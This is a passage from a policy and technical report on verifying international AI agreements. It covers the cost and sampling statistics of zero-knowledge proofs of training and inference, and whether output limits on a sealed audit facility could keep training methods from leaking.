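Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step took 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. These steps changed only a small add-on to the model, which makes them easier to prove than full training. Memory is also a limit. In their tests, proving one such step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has, and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

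*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, rather than proving the training steps. The computation needed therefore does not depend on how long the training was. Xia and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The proof cannot show which data or how much compute produced the checkpoint. The method might be adapted to test whether a checkpoint has memorized its declared data, since that test also depends on measuring a model's prediction error.

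#### The single-digit estimate

Peigné and colleagues estimate that preparing a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B for zero-knowledge checks would add an overhead of 2% to 10%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at around 500,000 times the training compute, but that figure is for proving all of the training. The lower figure covers only the preparation for proofs of a few sampled steps.

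Most of the 2% to 10% overhead comes from making training repeat exactly, which added 1.6% to 8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The rest comes from hashing six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Peigné and colleagues estimate that an optimized program would add 0.5% to 1.5% for this hashing, though their current method adds 1.6% to 3.3%. The 2% to 10% estimate also leaves out one common way of dividing a layer among chips. Making that method repeat exactly with existing software would reduce the network speed between the chips by 64% to 89%.

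After a challenge, the prover reruns the step on its own chips and feeds the intermediate values into the proof. The proof shows that these values match the hashes from the original run and that the arithmetic connecting them is correct, including the chip's rounding. Earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

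To save work, the proof checks only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of most large matrices. This check almost certainly finds an error if at least 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, but it finds one only 37% of the time if 0.01% are wrong.

Even so, each proof takes a lot of computation. Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving one step for a 2,048-token slice of the batch involves 26 trillion equations. They assume that one GPU can prove a million equations per second, which gives about 7,200 GPU-hours. Training on the same slice takes an H100 about 12 seconds, so the proof would take roughly 2 million times as much chip time.

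#### Proving only a sample

The prover needs to prove only the parts of the run that the verifier challenges, and it can do so after training. The verifier needs 29 random checks for a 95% chance of catching a prover that falsified a tenth of the run. If each check covers one slice, the proofs take about 210,000 GPU-hours, or 2% of a run of 10 million GPU-hours. The measured overhead for proving whole steps is a thousandfold, so proving 29 of the example run's 100,000 steps would take 29% of the run's compute, and proving all of them would take a thousand times as much compute as the run itself.

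The option that uses less compute can often miss forbidden data that makes up a small share of each step. A step in the example run contains about 29,000 slices of 2,048 tokens. If a prover put forbidden data into 1% of the slices in every step, 29 checks would miss it about 75% of the time.

Sampling works better for a finished model's answers, because there are so many of them. Cankaya considers 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model, where each proof takes 803 GPU-seconds. If 100 of those GPUs (0.05%) were set aside for proofs and no proof failed in a day, a verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

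Zero-knowledge proofs could also enforce compute limits directly. In the design by Peigné and colleagues, each step's proof updates a running total of compute and fails if the total exceeds the agreed maximum. The verifier would learn the limit, the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but not its architecture.

No one has yet produced such a zero-knowledge proof for the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné and colleagues call this the riskiest milestone, and they would have to redesign the protocol if it failed. In June 2026, they estimated that a deployable proof of concept was about three years away. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only part of the network. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as the backup plan and the sealed facility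 as the main one.

### Can an output limit protect algorithmic secrets?

Until proofs mature, the sealed facility remains the main option for hostile states, and it puts machines that the verifier trusts in contact with the prover's secrets. Some researchers think a strict limit on what can leave the room would make this safe. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold hidden channels out of a data centre below a few thousand bits per second, but much harder to eliminate them. The effect of a limit of 1,000 bits per second depends on the size of the secret:

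| Secret | Illustrative size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| The example model's weights | 2 terabytes | 500 years |
| The text for one segment | 24 gigabytes | 6 years |
| The training code | 1 megabyte | 2 hours |
| A description of a new training method | 5 kilobytes | 40 seconds |

The limit would protect the weights even if a thief could compress them a hundredfold, but it would not protect the methods. A competitor might value the methods more than the weights because it could use them in every later model. Even a limit a thousand times stricter, one bit per second, would hardly help. A machine could still send 290 kilobytes during a 27-day recomputation, enough for dozens of descriptions of the methods.

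Cankaya accepts that leaks of fewer than ten bits could matter in the audit room, where the verifier's programmable machines handle the secrets directly, but argues that such a small room can be much better protected than a whole data centre. That makes a low leak rate more plausible, but nobody has shown that such a room can stop a state's best hackers from extracting ten bits in a month.

Another approach is to keep the data off the verifier's machines. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes letting the prover recompute on its own hardware, in data centres that are supposed to run only finished models. The method can rule out a large secret training run but cannot show that a declared run used permitted data.

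An agreement could also require developers to disclose their training methods, which would leave less to steal. States that see those methods as their main advantage are unlikely to accept that. They could instead limit the verifier to an instructor with fixed circuits that can only hash and compare, so it could not search the code for valuable ideas or summarize them. The verifier could still check the recomputation, but it would have to rely on someone else's machine to search the training data for forbidden material.
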